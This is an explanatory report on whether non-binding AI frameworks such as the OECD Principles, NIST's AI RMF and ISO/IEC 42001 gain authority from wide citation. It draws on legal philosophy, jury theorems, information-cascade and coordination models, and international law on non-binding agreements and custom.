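# Do non-binding AI frameworks gain authority from being widely cited across jurisdictions?

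## What counts as a non-binding framework, a citation and authority

Non-binding AI frameworks are published sets of principles, practices or commitments about how people should build or use artificial intelligence. They impose no legal duties. Lawyers usually call such texts soft law, in contrast to the hard law of statutes, regulations and treaties. International organisations, governments, standards bodies and AI companies have issued dozens of them since the late 2010s, and their drafters routinely name, copy and compare one another's texts.

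Some lawyers think non-binding AI frameworks gain authority from mutual citation. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, describes G20 and European Union references to OECD and UNESCO guidelines as "reinforcing their authority even in the absence of formal legal obligations". That may be right, but "citation" covers at least five practices and "authority" at least three kinds of standing, and the claim could hold for some combinations and fail for others.

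Even "soft law" has no agreed boundary. Rochel (2022), in *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, sorted 41 AI ethics guidelines by who enacted them and what legal effects they could have. How many count as soft law depends on one's theory of international law, and Rochel allows that some issuers may use the label to make an ethical text look like law. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, warns that people who mistake voluntary guidelines for law wrongly believe that rules protect them. The British government, for instance, called its policy a "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" although it contained no binding requirements, while the EU's AI Act, also called "regulation", carries financial penalties. The term "non-binding framework" avoids the dispute because the only test is whether the text creates a duty by itself.

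### The main frameworks

The OECD AI Principles are the oldest of the relevant texts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, adopted them in May 2019 as part of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It revised the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and much of the remaining text in May 2024, producing the current version. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD treats it as a political commitment and expects adhering countries to do their best to carry it out.

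UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. Member states must report periodically on what they have done to implement it, as Pasqua explains, but they face no legal sanction for doing little.

In the United States the central text is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, released on 26 January 2023. Congress ordered NIST to write it, but nobody has to use it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes itself as voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. Version 1.0 remains current while NIST revises it, partly because the White House told the agency in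 July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

Two standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It is a voluntary standard and the first international one for AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its own AI.

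At the end of 2023, the G7 produced the International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems through its Hiroshima AI Process. The code carries no legal penalties. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, the OECD Principles fed into it, so two of the most-cited texts in the field are not independent of each other.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to hard law. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, which is binding on them. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the code's three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs up to the safety and security chapter agrees to write a framework for managing severe risks, review it at least every twelve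 months, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

Developers had begun writing frontier safety frameworks before the code existed. These are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from a developer's most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Each company revises its own framework when it chooses. Publishing one was voluntary at first, but a 2025 California statute now requires it of the largest developers.

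### Five practices that go by the name of citation

A mention is the weakest kind of citation, in which one body names another's framework in its own document. The G20 and EU references to OECD and UNESCO guidelines are mentions. Pasqua also reports that an OECD database lists more than 900 national policies and initiatives, in over 80 countries, that align with the OECD Principles. Alignment is weaker evidence than a mention, because a policy can align with a text its drafters never read.

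Text reuse means copying or closely adapting another document's wording, with or without credit. NIST, for example, labels its definition of an AI system "Adapted from" the OECD Recommendation of 2019 and an ISO/IEC standard. NIST's definition still refers to "real or virtual environments", although the OECD replaced "real" with "physical" in its 2023 revision. The OECD definition is also used well beyond NIST. Drafters can also reuse a structure. In February 2026 a partnership led by the US Treasury finished a framework for banks and other financial firms that keeps NIST's four functions and sets out 230 controls under them. This framework is not mandatory either, according to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

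A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another, so a firm already following one can see how much of the other it has covered. NIST offers an AI RMF crosswalk alongside the framework on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. A match shows that two texts deal with the same subject, but not that either issuer endorses the other or that a firm following one text has satisfied the other.

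A statutory reference is the first kind of citation to involve binding law. A legislature names a framework, or a class of frameworks, and attaches a legal effect to it. In 2025, Texas gave a defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile. Procurement rules can do something similar. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that federal acquisition rules require contractors to implement SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that NIST publishes. The article says NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres, which is voluntary for private firms, is likely to become a requirement for contractors in the same way. In both cases, the duty or defence comes from the law that names the framework.

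Finally, a judge may use a framework in the reasoning of a decision. This is most likely in negligence law, where a court has to decide what level of care to expect of a reasonable firm (the standard of care). NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity is not binding, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warns companies that plaintiffs and regulators may treat it as a "de facto benchmark" for reasonable security. This is a prediction by commentators, but if a judge accepted such an argument, the framework would help determine who is liable.

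### Legal, persuasive and practical authority

A text has legal authority if a court or official must apply it or take it into account. This authority need not depend on how widely the text is cited. For example, an OECD Decision binds every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it, even if it is never cited. A Recommendation binds no members. The OECD adopted its AI Principles as a Recommendation in 2019, so they remain non-binding even though 900 policies align with them.

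A source has persuasive authority if a court may rely on it but does not have to, as with a textbook or a judgment from another country. Lawyers distinguish such sources from those a judge must follow and those a judge would be embarrassed to cite. Non-binding frameworks can be candidates for persuasive authority.

Practical authority here means a text's power to change what regulators or developers do, whatever its legal status. (Philosophers use the term more narrowly, for authority over action as opposed to belief.) The AI RMF seems to have some. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure when revising it. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that in their letter they called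 the AI RMF a "common language" and said companies had invested heavily in implementing it. Trade associations have their own reasons to praise a voluntary framework, since the alternative might be a compulsory one, but the money already spent on implementation is still a change in conduct that no court ordered.

### The philosophers' test

The standard view in legal philosophy is that authority is content-independent, meaning that the reason to comply with an instruction comes from its source and not from its merits. This distinguishes an authority from a useful document. Schauer (2008), in *Authority and Authorities*, illustrates the point with a 1916 New York case, *MacPherson v. Buick*. Judge Cardozo held that a manufacturer could be liable to consumers who had no contract with it, because he thought this was the better rule. Lower-court judges in New York then had to reach the same result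 because Cardozo's court had said so, whether or not they agreed that the rule was better. Shecaira (2011), in *Legal Scholarship as a Source of Law*, similarly defines sources of law as documents or practices that give judges content-independent reasons for deciding cases.

A developer's engineers might test a model for bias before release because they read NIST's AI RMF and found the case for testing convincing. If they would now test even without the recommendation, they have learned from the framework but are not treating it as an authority. They are treating it as an authority if they test because NIST recommends it and would stop if NIST dropped the recommendation. An outside observer would see the same testing in both cases, which makes it hard to measure authority from conduct.

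The test raises a problem for the phrase "persuasive authority", which Schauer argues is a contradiction. A judge convinced by a foreign court's reasoning is learning from that court, as she might from anyone, while a judge who follows the court because of what it is doesn't need its reasoning. He prefers "optional authority", which still allows for real deference, because a judge who distrusts her own grasp of securities law may choose to follow a more experienced court even if she can't check its conclusions. *Reasoning with persuasive precedent* (2017) replies that this account neglects theoretical authority, the kind an expert has over what others should believe. On that view, a persuasive source is a theoretical authority that also gives its reader a reason to act. The reply fits AI frameworks fairly well, since much of what NIST or ISO offers is expertise.

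The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in his "service conception" that people should defer to an authority when they would do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, to follow its directives than to judge each case themselves. The directive then replaces their own weighing of those reasons instead of being one more reason to weigh. By this standard, a small firm with no risk staff may well have reason to defer to the AI RMF, while a frontier developer with a large evaluation team may have much less. Citations by other bodies matter only as evidence that the framework's advice is good, and only if those bodies checked it.

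Frameworks that serve as a common vocabulary are an important exception. When auditors, suppliers and customers all use NIST's four functions, their use gives a firm a reason to do the same, even if it thinks three or five functions would be better. Because this reason doesn't depend on the framework's merits, citation could create authority here instead of reflecting it.

Schauer goes further and argues that legal sources in general become "progressively more and more authoritative as they are increasingly used and accepted". English courts once refused to hear citations to living authors, but that rule faded after the House of Lords cited one in 1945. On his account, anyone who cites a source vouches for it and also makes it more respectable to cite others of its type, so a judge who relied on the AI RMF would make ISO/IEC 42001 easier to cite. The mechanism is plausible, but Schauer supports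 it with illustrations and not a systematic count. His examples also come mostly from lawyers and judges who share a profession and often a court system, while regulators in Brasília and Brussels do not answer to one another in that way.

Many citations also carry very little weight. Griffin, in *Dethroning the Hierarchy of Authority*, observes that lawyers regard analysis without supporting authority as illegitimate and value having many citations, a habit that produces footnotes whether or not the sources influenced anyone. According to Schauer, a citation offered as "support" often shows only that someone has made the same point before. He counts this as weak authority, because readers are expected to find the point slightly more plausible for that reason alone.

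### Changing a text's standing or recording it

A further citation by a regulator, court or developer changes a framework's standing if it gives anyone a reason to follow the framework that they would otherwise lack, or at least leads them to behave as if they had one. This test assumes that the framework's wording and quality, its issuer's expertise and every statute in force stay the same. If the citation makes no such difference, it only records standing that the framework gained in some other way.

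The answer may depend on the kind of authority. Wide citation gives a framework legal authority if a court or official must now do something they could previously decline to do. It gives the framework persuasive authority if a judge who relies on it now has a stronger justification for doing so, and practical authority if regulators or firms act differently as a result.

Counting citations cannot show whether citation gives a text authority, because a good text from a respected issuer will attract both citations and compliance even if the citations add nothing to its authority. Schauer's best example has this problem. Massachusetts appeal courts have cited Liacos's *Handbook of Massachusetts Evidence* more than a thousand times, and he thinks only a brave or foolhardy lawyer would argue a point of evidence there without addressing it. Those citations may have given the book its authority,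 but so may the standing of its original author, Paul Liacos, who was chief justice of the state's highest court.

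## Models of when agreement among many adopters is evidence

The thousand citations to Liacos's handbook could come from a thousand judges who each checked it and found it sound. They could also come from a few judges who checked it and many who copied them, or from lawyers who use the book because everyone else in the courtroom does. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have modelled all three situations, and the value of one more citation is very different in each.

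### The jury theorem

In *The Law of Other States* (2006), the American law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued that a court or legislature has a reason to follow what most other states have decided. They relied on a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the voters decide independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. For an odd number of voters n, that chance is

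P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum takes in every k that makes a majority.

If each voter is right 60% of the time, three voters produce a correct majority about 65% of the time, 11 voters about 75%, and 101 voters about 98%. Individual voters are no more accurate in the larger groups, so the gain comes entirely from independent errors cancelling out. The effect reverses when each voter is right only 40% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters is then right about 2% of the time.

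Posner and Sunstein treat states as the voters, on three conditions. Each state must base its decision on its own information about what works. The states must be similar enough that a good answer in one is likely to be good in another. And they must decide independently. Rosenkranz, in *Condorcet and the Constitution*, a critical response published the next year, notes that Posner and Sunstein meant the argument to apply generally, to common law, statutes and constitutions, and to legislators as well as judges. It therefore also covers a regulator choosing an AI framework.

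Citations are unreliable as votes for two reasons. Many mentions don't express a choice, since a government that lists the OECD Principles among nine international initiatives has not chosen them over the other eight. Citation counts also leave out governments that considered a framework and rejected it. If forty governments cite a framework and another forty-five studied it and decided against it without saying so, the majority rejected it, but a citation count would show forty in favor and none against.

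Suppose, though, that an observer did have the full tally. With p at 60%, each independent vote in favour multiplies the odds that the framework is a good one by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each vote against divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. An observer who starts at even odds and sees forty governments split 24 to 16 should put the odds that the framework is good at about 26 to 1, a probability of 96%.

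If all forty governments endorsed a framework, the odds that it is good would in theory rise to about 11 million to one. But if each government judged independently and was right 60% of the time, the chance of all forty endorsing even an excellent framework would be about one in 750 million. Unanimity would therefore suggest that the question was much easier than assumed, or that the governments were not deciding independently.

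Theorists dispute both Condorcet's premises and his conclusions. *Jury Theorems*, an encyclopedia entry on this literature, describes rival theorems in which a small group does best, or in which even an enormous group can be wrong. Much of the disagreement is about the assumption that members judge independently, which is also the assumption most obviously in doubt for adopters of AI frameworks.

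### When later adopters can see earlier ones

Governments choose frameworks one after another and in public. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, asked what happens when people see their predecessors' choices but not the information behind them. One of their examples is a referee who learns that two other journals have rejected the paper on her desk. She can't judge its quality perfectly, so it is rational for her to lean towards rejection. If the earlier rejections sway her enough, she will reject the paper whatever she thinks of it herself, and the referee at a fourth journal will learn nothing new from her decision.

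The same thing can happen with frameworks. Suppose a framework is equally likely to be good or bad, and each government makes a private assessment that is right 60% of the time. The first government follows its assessment. The second sees that choice and makes its own assessment. If its assessment agrees with the first government's choice, it follows both. If they conflict, the evidence is tied, and we assume it follows its own assessment. So each of the first two choices reveals that government's own assessment.

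If the first two governments both adopted, the third has two assessments in favour and at most one against, its own, so it adopts regardless of what it found. The fourth can work out that the third would have adopted either way, so it learns nothing from the third and faces the same choice. It adopts too, as does every government after it. If the first two split, their assessments cancel and the third is in the same position as the first. An information cascade therefore begins as soon as adoptions outnumber rejections by two, or the reverse.

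In each fresh pair, both governments are right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². Otherwise the process restarts. The cascade that eventually forms is therefore right with probability

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

which is 0.36/0.52, or about 69%, when p is 0.6. The number of adopters does not appear in the formula. On average slightly fewer than four governments use their own information before the cascade starts, and there is a 97% chance that it has started after ten decisions.

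If forty governments adopted a framework in a cascade, their unanimous support provides only as much evidence as two independent assessments, or odds of 2.25 to 1. This is much weaker evidence than the 24–16 split among governments that assessed the framework independently, which gave odds of 26 to 1.

The figure depends on how governments break ties. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model they toss a coin, and the cascade is then right only about 63% of the time, because the second government sometimes adopts against its own assessment and the third can't tell when this has happened. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of three decades of this research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) conclude that a little overconfidence helps everyone else. A second government that slightly overrates its own judgement will follow it instead of tossing a coin,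 so its decision reveals its assessment to later governments.

A well-informed leader can make a cascade less accurate. Suppose the first government's assessment is right 65% of the time and everyone else's 60%. Every later government should then defer to the first, even when its own assessment disagrees. The cascade starts immediately and is right 65% of the time, compared with 69% if every government were right 60% of the time. In the survey's example, judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following senior ones. AI governance has mostly followed the opposite order, with the OECD and NIST going early and smaller bodies coming later. This order does no harm if the leader is much better than the rest, because a leader who is right 90% of the time produces a cascade that is right 90% of the time. But the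 evidence is then the leader's expertise, and agreement from the forty followers adds nothing to it.

Governments can escape a cascade by publishing their reasoning. If each adopter released the assessment behind its choice, later adopters could count assessments instead of choices, and the evidence would keep accumulating as Condorcet's theorem predicts. A citation accompanied by the regulator's own consultation results or test data is therefore stronger evidence than a citation alone.

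Giving people more options can also prevent cascades. The survey explains that cascades depend on people having only a few options, such as adopting or rejecting. When people can adjust their choice by degrees, their private information usually shows in what they choose, and those who choose later can keep learning from it. For example, a government that rewrites a third of NIST's text reveals something about what it thought of that third. On this account, careful adaptation is better evidence of a framework's quality than wholesale endorsement, although it looks like weaker support.

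A small amount of new public information can also break a cascade. After forty adoptions, the lead in favour of the framework is still worth only two private assessments. A single unfavourable published evaluation, no more reliable than one government's private assessment, would reduce that lead to one. The forty-first government would then have to rely on its own judgement.

The 1992 paper gives a possible example from farming. In one New Mexico village of 84 growers, the share planting a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947. It fell to 3% two years later, even though the hybrid yielded three times as much, because the villagers decided it tasted worse. The paper also includes a calculation of how much occasional public evidence helps. When private signals are right 75% of the time, the chance of ending up in the correct cascade is 81% with no public evidence. An average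 of one public signal per thousand decisions raises it to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

A cascade can break when people merely suspect that circumstances have changed. In one example from the survey, there is a 5% chance that the better option has switched after a hundred decisions. The next person then relies on her own information again, and the crowd has a more than 9% chance of reversing itself. This seems relevant to AI because a framework that governments assessed against the chatbots of 2023 may be a poor fit for the agents of 2026. If governments were mainly imitating one another, their support for older frameworks should be unstable.

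### Partial influence and shared evidence

Real governments defer to one another only in part. *Courts of Many Minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2012) examines partial deference among courts. The paper responds to a book in which Sunstein traced several theories of constitutional interpretation to the idea that many minds are better than one. One of these theories would have judges defer to earlier courts, and another to foreign courts. Both face what the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule calls the "Burkean Paradox". A tradition is supposed to combine the judgment of many past judges, but if each of them deferred to the last, it reflects the judgment of very few.

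The risk of a wrong cascade depends on how much weight judges give their own views. In the basic cascade model, a judge counts her own assessment the same as anyone else's. Spiekermann and Goodin also consider judges who give their own more weight, and they cite psychological experiments in which people revised their beliefs less than the evidence warranted. Suppose each government treats its own assessment as equal to three earlier ones. It then defers only when earlier assessments favor one side by four. If each assessment is right with probability p, the cascade is right with probability p⁴/(p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴), or about 84% when p is 0.6. About 13 governments decide for themselves before the cascade starts, compared with four in the basic model.

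A government that sees a lead of two and still follows its own contrary assessment is choosing the option more likely to be wrong. Later governments benefit because they can learn from its choice. A small ministry with no AI specialists has little reason to make that sacrifice, and even less if a proper assessment would cost it money.

Spiekermann and Goodin also model opinion leaders, whom each voter copies with some probability. Their model was meant for electorates, but it suits a field in which many drafters look to one agency. If 101 governments and a leader would each be right 60% of the time on their own judgment, and each government copies the leader with probability one half, about 80% of the governments will be right when the leader is right, but only about 30% when the leader is wrong. The majority therefore follows the leader and is right 60% of the time, compared with 98% for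 the majority of 101 independent governments. In a very large group with the same accuracy, the majority follows a mistaken leader once the probability of copying passes one in six.

The size of a majority is therefore a poor guide to its reliability. In Spiekermann and Goodin's comparison, a large electorate in which each voter is right 51% of the time will probably reach the right answer by a tiny margin, while one that follows a mistaken leader will reach the wrong answer by a landslide.

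Governments that don't copy each other can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same sources. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that Condorcet's independence condition requires the truth to be the latest common cause of the votes. In a courtroom, the evidence that every juror saw is a later common cause. Adding jurors then makes the majority more likely to interpret the evidence correctly, but doesn't reduce the chance that the evidence is misleading. If the evidence supports the right verdict 80% of the time, a very large jury that interprets evidence well will be right about 80% of the time. Officials who write AI policy often draw on the same OECD reports, published incidents and consultants, so the reliability of their agreement probably has a similar limit.

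Dietrich has argued that an analyst can justify Condorcet's assumption of independence or his assumption of competence, but not both at once. If the analyst holds shared influences fixed, for example by assuming that everybody read a particular briefing, the readers' remaining errors may well be independent. But the briefing may be a bad one, and then each reader could be wrong more often than right. In their later book *An epistemic theory of democracy*, Goodin and Spiekermann propose other ways of interpreting the two conditions so that jury theorems apply more widely. A more generous interpretation makes the theorem usable, but forty readings of one report still don't provide as much evidence as forty separate reports.

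### Whether foreign states count as jurors

Rosenkranz objected to Posner and Sunstein on different grounds. He wrote during a dispute over the US Supreme Court's use of foreign law, and he addressed only its use in interpreting the US Constitution. He argues that Condorcet was a universalist who imagined people everywhere seeking the correct answer to the same questions. The framers of the Constitution knew Condorcet's ideas and rejected many of them. They divided power between two chambers, between states and a federal government, and between judges and local juries, so that bodies with different perspectives would answer subtly different questions. The Constitution therefore has several "juries" of its own, and Rosenkranz finds nothing in it to suggest that foreign governments are among them.

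Posner and Sunstein had already conceded that if the Constitution means what it meant to the people who adopted it, what other countries do today is usually irrelevant. In their reply, *On Learning from Others* (2007), they maintain that whether Condorcet influenced the founders has no bearing on whether his theorem gives courts a reason to treat foreign law as relevant information.

The reply seems right within its limits. Rosenkranz asks who is entitled to decide, while Posner and Sunstein ask what the decider can learn from, and jurors can learn from a witness who has no vote. Because the reply concerns only evidence, it doesn't show that a widely adopted framework has legal authority. Even if a judge were 98% sure that a framework was good, because 101 independent governments had adopted it, that would not oblige her to apply it.

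The most important part of the objection for AI frameworks is the requirement that every voter answer the same question. A central bank that recommends the AI RMF to lenders with large compliance departments is answering a different question from a court that must decide what a ten-person start-up should have done. A government that picks a framework because its main trading partner uses it isn't judging the framework's quality. Even if such votes were fully independent, a judge might learn little from them about the case in front of her.

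### Following a text because others follow it

The models so far assume that each adopter cares only about choosing a good framework, but adopters often also want to choose the same one as everybody else. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes asking people where in New York they would go to meet someone if they hadn't agreed on a place. Many chose Grand Central Station. The station isn't an especially good place to meet, but each person could guess that the other would think of it. Solutions that stand out in this way are now called focal points.

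In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that people keep to because they expect others to, although a different one would have worked if everyone had followed it instead. Driving on the right is the usual example. The legal scholar Richard McAdams applied the idea to law. When traffic lights fail, a bystander who steps into the junction and directs cars will often get drivers to obey, though she has no legal power and may know nothing about traffic. Drivers follow her signals because they expect other drivers to, and ignoring her risks a crash. McAdams argues that law can guide conduct in the same way, apart from any threat of punishment. If so, a non-binding text that everyone has seen could also guide conduct.

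Consider a developer that sells a model in five countries and can organise its safety documentation around framework A or framework B. Either costs $1 million to set up. For each regulator that uses the other framework, the developer must spend a further $400,000 on converting its documents. B is the better framework and prevents an extra $300,000 in expected losses from accidents. The developer's net costs, in millions of dollars, depend on how many of the five regulators use A:

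| Regulators using A | Net cost of choosing A | Net cost of choosing B | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.7 | B |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.1 | B |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | B |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | A |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.3 | A |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.7 | A |

Once three regulators use A, the developer should choose it, even if its engineers know that B is better. Nobody has made a mistake or ignored any information. Each further regulator improves A's position by $800,000, so the fifth matters as much as the first, whereas in a cascade everyone after the second in a row adds no evidence.

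Regulators have a similar incentive. If most developers already document their work under A, a regulator that insists on B will get worse paperwork and more complaints. Both sides can therefore settle on A and stay there, even though everyone would be better off moving to B together. In this example, each developer loses $300,000 by staying with A.

The developer's choice depends on which documents regulators will accept. A regulator that praises A in a speech but accepts documentation in any format doesn't change any of the numbers in the table. Citation matters here only if it changes what people expect of one another, which is most likely early on, before anyone has paid the set-up cost and while a third regulator could still join the first two.

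In this model, a good crosswalk gives adopters less reason to follow the most popular framework, because it makes converting documents between frameworks cheaper. This is true even though a crosswalk's existence suggests that a framework is established, since nobody bothers to map a text that nobody uses. If conversion costs $50,000 per regulator instead of $400,000, the developer should choose B even when all five regulators use A, because the five conversions cost $250,000 and B saves $300,000.

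Imitation and coordination can also combine. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch note that even where people benefit from matching each other, a cascade may determine which option they all choose. Two governments might adopt a framework on thin evidence, a few others might copy them, and developers might then build their compliance departments around it. By then the framework is no more likely to be good than it was after the second adoption, but it has become expensive to leave.

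People who want both to be right and to match others have a further reason to rely on prominent texts. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 2002 that such people give public information more weight than its accuracy deserves, because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. A judge who wants to read "reasonable care" both correctly and as other judges will might rely on the AI RMF more than its merits justify.

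### How to tell the models apart

A framework gains no legal authority under any of these models, because a court that was free to disregard the text remains free to do so. The models differ in the other kinds of authority they support and in the observable evidence each would produce.

| Why adopters agree | What the fortieth adopter adds | Authority supported | Effect of one credible negative evaluation |
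|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment | As much evidence as the first | Persuasive, and stronger with each adopter | Small |
| Cascade | No evidence | Practical, with a weak claim to be persuasive | Later adopters reconsider, and support may collapse |
| Coordination | No evidence of quality, but another reason to conform | Practical, and stronger with each user | Small, unless everyone can switch together |

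A negative evaluation would distinguish a cascade from independent assessment and coordination, because only a cascade is fragile. According to Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, conformity that rests on sanctions or on the benefits of matching grows more robust as adopters join, whereas conformity in a cascade stays brittle. An observer could distinguish independent assessment from coordination by checking what adopters do when matching no longer benefits them. If regulators began to accept any recognised framework, developers who had been coordinating would gradually move to whichever they thought best, while those who had chosen on the merits would keep the framework they had.

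Documents can help distinguish independent assessment from copying even without such a shock. Independent assessors should disagree fairly often and leave records of their own testing or consultation. Copiers tend to reproduce each other's wording, including its mistakes and outdated phrases, and researchers have measured this kind of copying between US states. Shared wording doesn't prove that governments skipped their own assessment, though, because those that want compatible rules have good reason to use identical text.

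The trade associations' letter about the AI RMF looks most like coordination, because a shared vocabulary and money already spent would be reasons to keep the framework even if a rival were better. NIST's revision may be a harder test of why regulators adopted the framework. A regulator that assessed version 1.0 for itself should have a view on whether the passages the White House wants removed were useful. One that adopted it to stay compatible will mostly want to know which version its counterparts and the firms it supervises intend to use. One that only followed other adopters has no view of its own and will probably wait to see what the first few others do.

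## What international, European and trade law say about non-binding texts

Some legal rules limit how freely courts and governments can disregard a non-binding text. Such a text can help to prove a rule of international custom, national courts in the EU must consider certain recommendations, and a trade agreement obliges governments to base some regulations on voluntary standards. Of these rules, custom depends most on numbers, but lawyers count the states that act from a sense of legal obligation, and a citation rarely shows that a state has done so.

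### Agreements that create no obligations

The International Law Commission, a group of 34 legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, drafts and clarifies rules of international law. In 2023 it took up non-binding agreements between states. Governments sign more and more memorandums of understanding and joint declarations, and sometimes disagree about whether one is a treaty. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, by Forteau (2025), who leads the work, found that governments wanted clarification without new rules that would make such agreements less flexible. Austria had doubts even about publishing "draft conclusions", because the Commission had used that form for sources of law, and non-binding agreements are not a source of law.

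The International Law Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on 5 June 2026, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). On 27 July it approved the chapter on them for its annual report, and it issued the final report on 14 September (International Law Commission, 2026).

Draft conclusion 3 defines a non-legally binding international agreement as any written agreement between states, between international organisations, or between states and international organisations, which "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effects under international law. Agreements made by ministries, agencies and cities count too, but companies are outside the topic. Fife (2026), speaking for the drafters in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained that they left out the phrase "other entities" because readers might take it to include private ones.

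The drafters added "as such" because an agreement that binds nobody may still have legal consequences, which the Commission will examine at later sessions. The clearest example is treaty interpretation, where the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means. Several members of the Commission pointed out that this later agreement need not be binding. If all the parties to the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI published a non-binding statement of what "artificial intelligence system" covers, a court applying the convention would have to consider it. The court would not have to consider the same statement if it came from forty countries outside the convention.

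Other possible effects are more controversial. Santalova (2026) reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that members of the International Law Commission discussed the role of non-binding agreements in forming custom and in preparing treaties. They were warier of estoppel, which stops a state from going back on a position that others have relied on. Oyarzabal (2024), a Commission member, had reservations even about using such agreements to interpret other rules, because they are not a source of international law.

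Whether an agreement binds depends on what its participants intended, which the Commission would assess case by case. Forteau had proposed that an express statement of that intention should be "sufficient". The Commission changed this to "normally sufficient" because another clause, such as one on settling disputes, might contradict a disclaimer. An agreement's name isn't decisive either. In a maritime dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice found that a "memorandum of understanding" was a treaty.

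Fife mentions the circumstances of a text's adoption and the participants' later conduct as relevant evidence when the text is unclear, but does not mention citation by outsiders. If the G7 governments began to treat their AI code of conduct as obligatory among themselves, a court might reconsider what they had intended, but a Brazilian policy paper that quoted the code would not be evidence of their intentions.

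Few of the well-known AI frameworks fit the definition. Two texts that probably do, though they are less often called frameworks, are the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023, and a 2024 memorandum in which the American and British governments agreed to work together on testing AI models. The Commission has not ruled on any AI instrument, so the classification below is this report's own application of the draft text.

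| Text | Who made it | Inside the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| US–UK memorandum on testing (2024) | Two government departments | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Probably, so far as it contains commitments and not only shared opinions |
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | Seven governments, for use by companies | Probably, as between the governments; a company's promise to follow it is outside |
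| OECD and UNESCO recommendations | Governing bodies of international organisations | Doubtful, because the organisation adopts them and states do not conclude them with each other |
| AI RMF | One agency of one government | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Two non-governmental standards bodies | No |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Companies | No |

A framework loses nothing by being excluded, since inclusion would only confirm that it isn't binding. The more important question is whether a non-binding text can come to state a binding rule.

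### How practice becomes custom

Customary international law binds states without any treaty. The standard account of how to identify it is the International Law Commission's, which the UN General Assembly annexed to its resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2018). A customary rule requires a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as law, known as *opinio juris*. A court must find separate evidence for each element.

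A practice is general if it is widespread, representative and consistent. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* sets no fixed number of states that must take part. The assessment must include the states that the rule would particularly affect. For a rule on navigation, these include coastal states and the states where ships are registered. For a rule about frontier AI, they would presumably include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

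A widely used rule can fail to become general international law if states' practice is inconsistent. In 1951 the International Court of Justice considered a ten-mile limit that some states used when drawing their sea boundaries across bays. The Court held that this was not a general rule of international law because other states used different limits. Small deviations do not prevent a rule from forming, and a practice can become general quickly, although the International Law Commission rejects the idea of "instant custom".

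Company conduct does not count as practice in customary international law and matters only indirectly, when states endorse or react to it. Twenty developers could copy one another's frontier safety frameworks without creating custom. California's statute requiring such frameworks does count, because the acts of a country's territorial units are acts of that country, but the International Law Commission would usually give more weight to the central government's acts.

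Acceptance as law is the harder condition for AI frameworks to meet. States must follow the practice because they believe the law requires or permits it, not merely for convenience, courtesy or political advantage. The Commission gives the example of the red carpet, which governments everywhere roll out for visiting heads of state, though none of them thinks international law requires it. A practice that states consider themselves free to follow or disregard does not contribute to custom.

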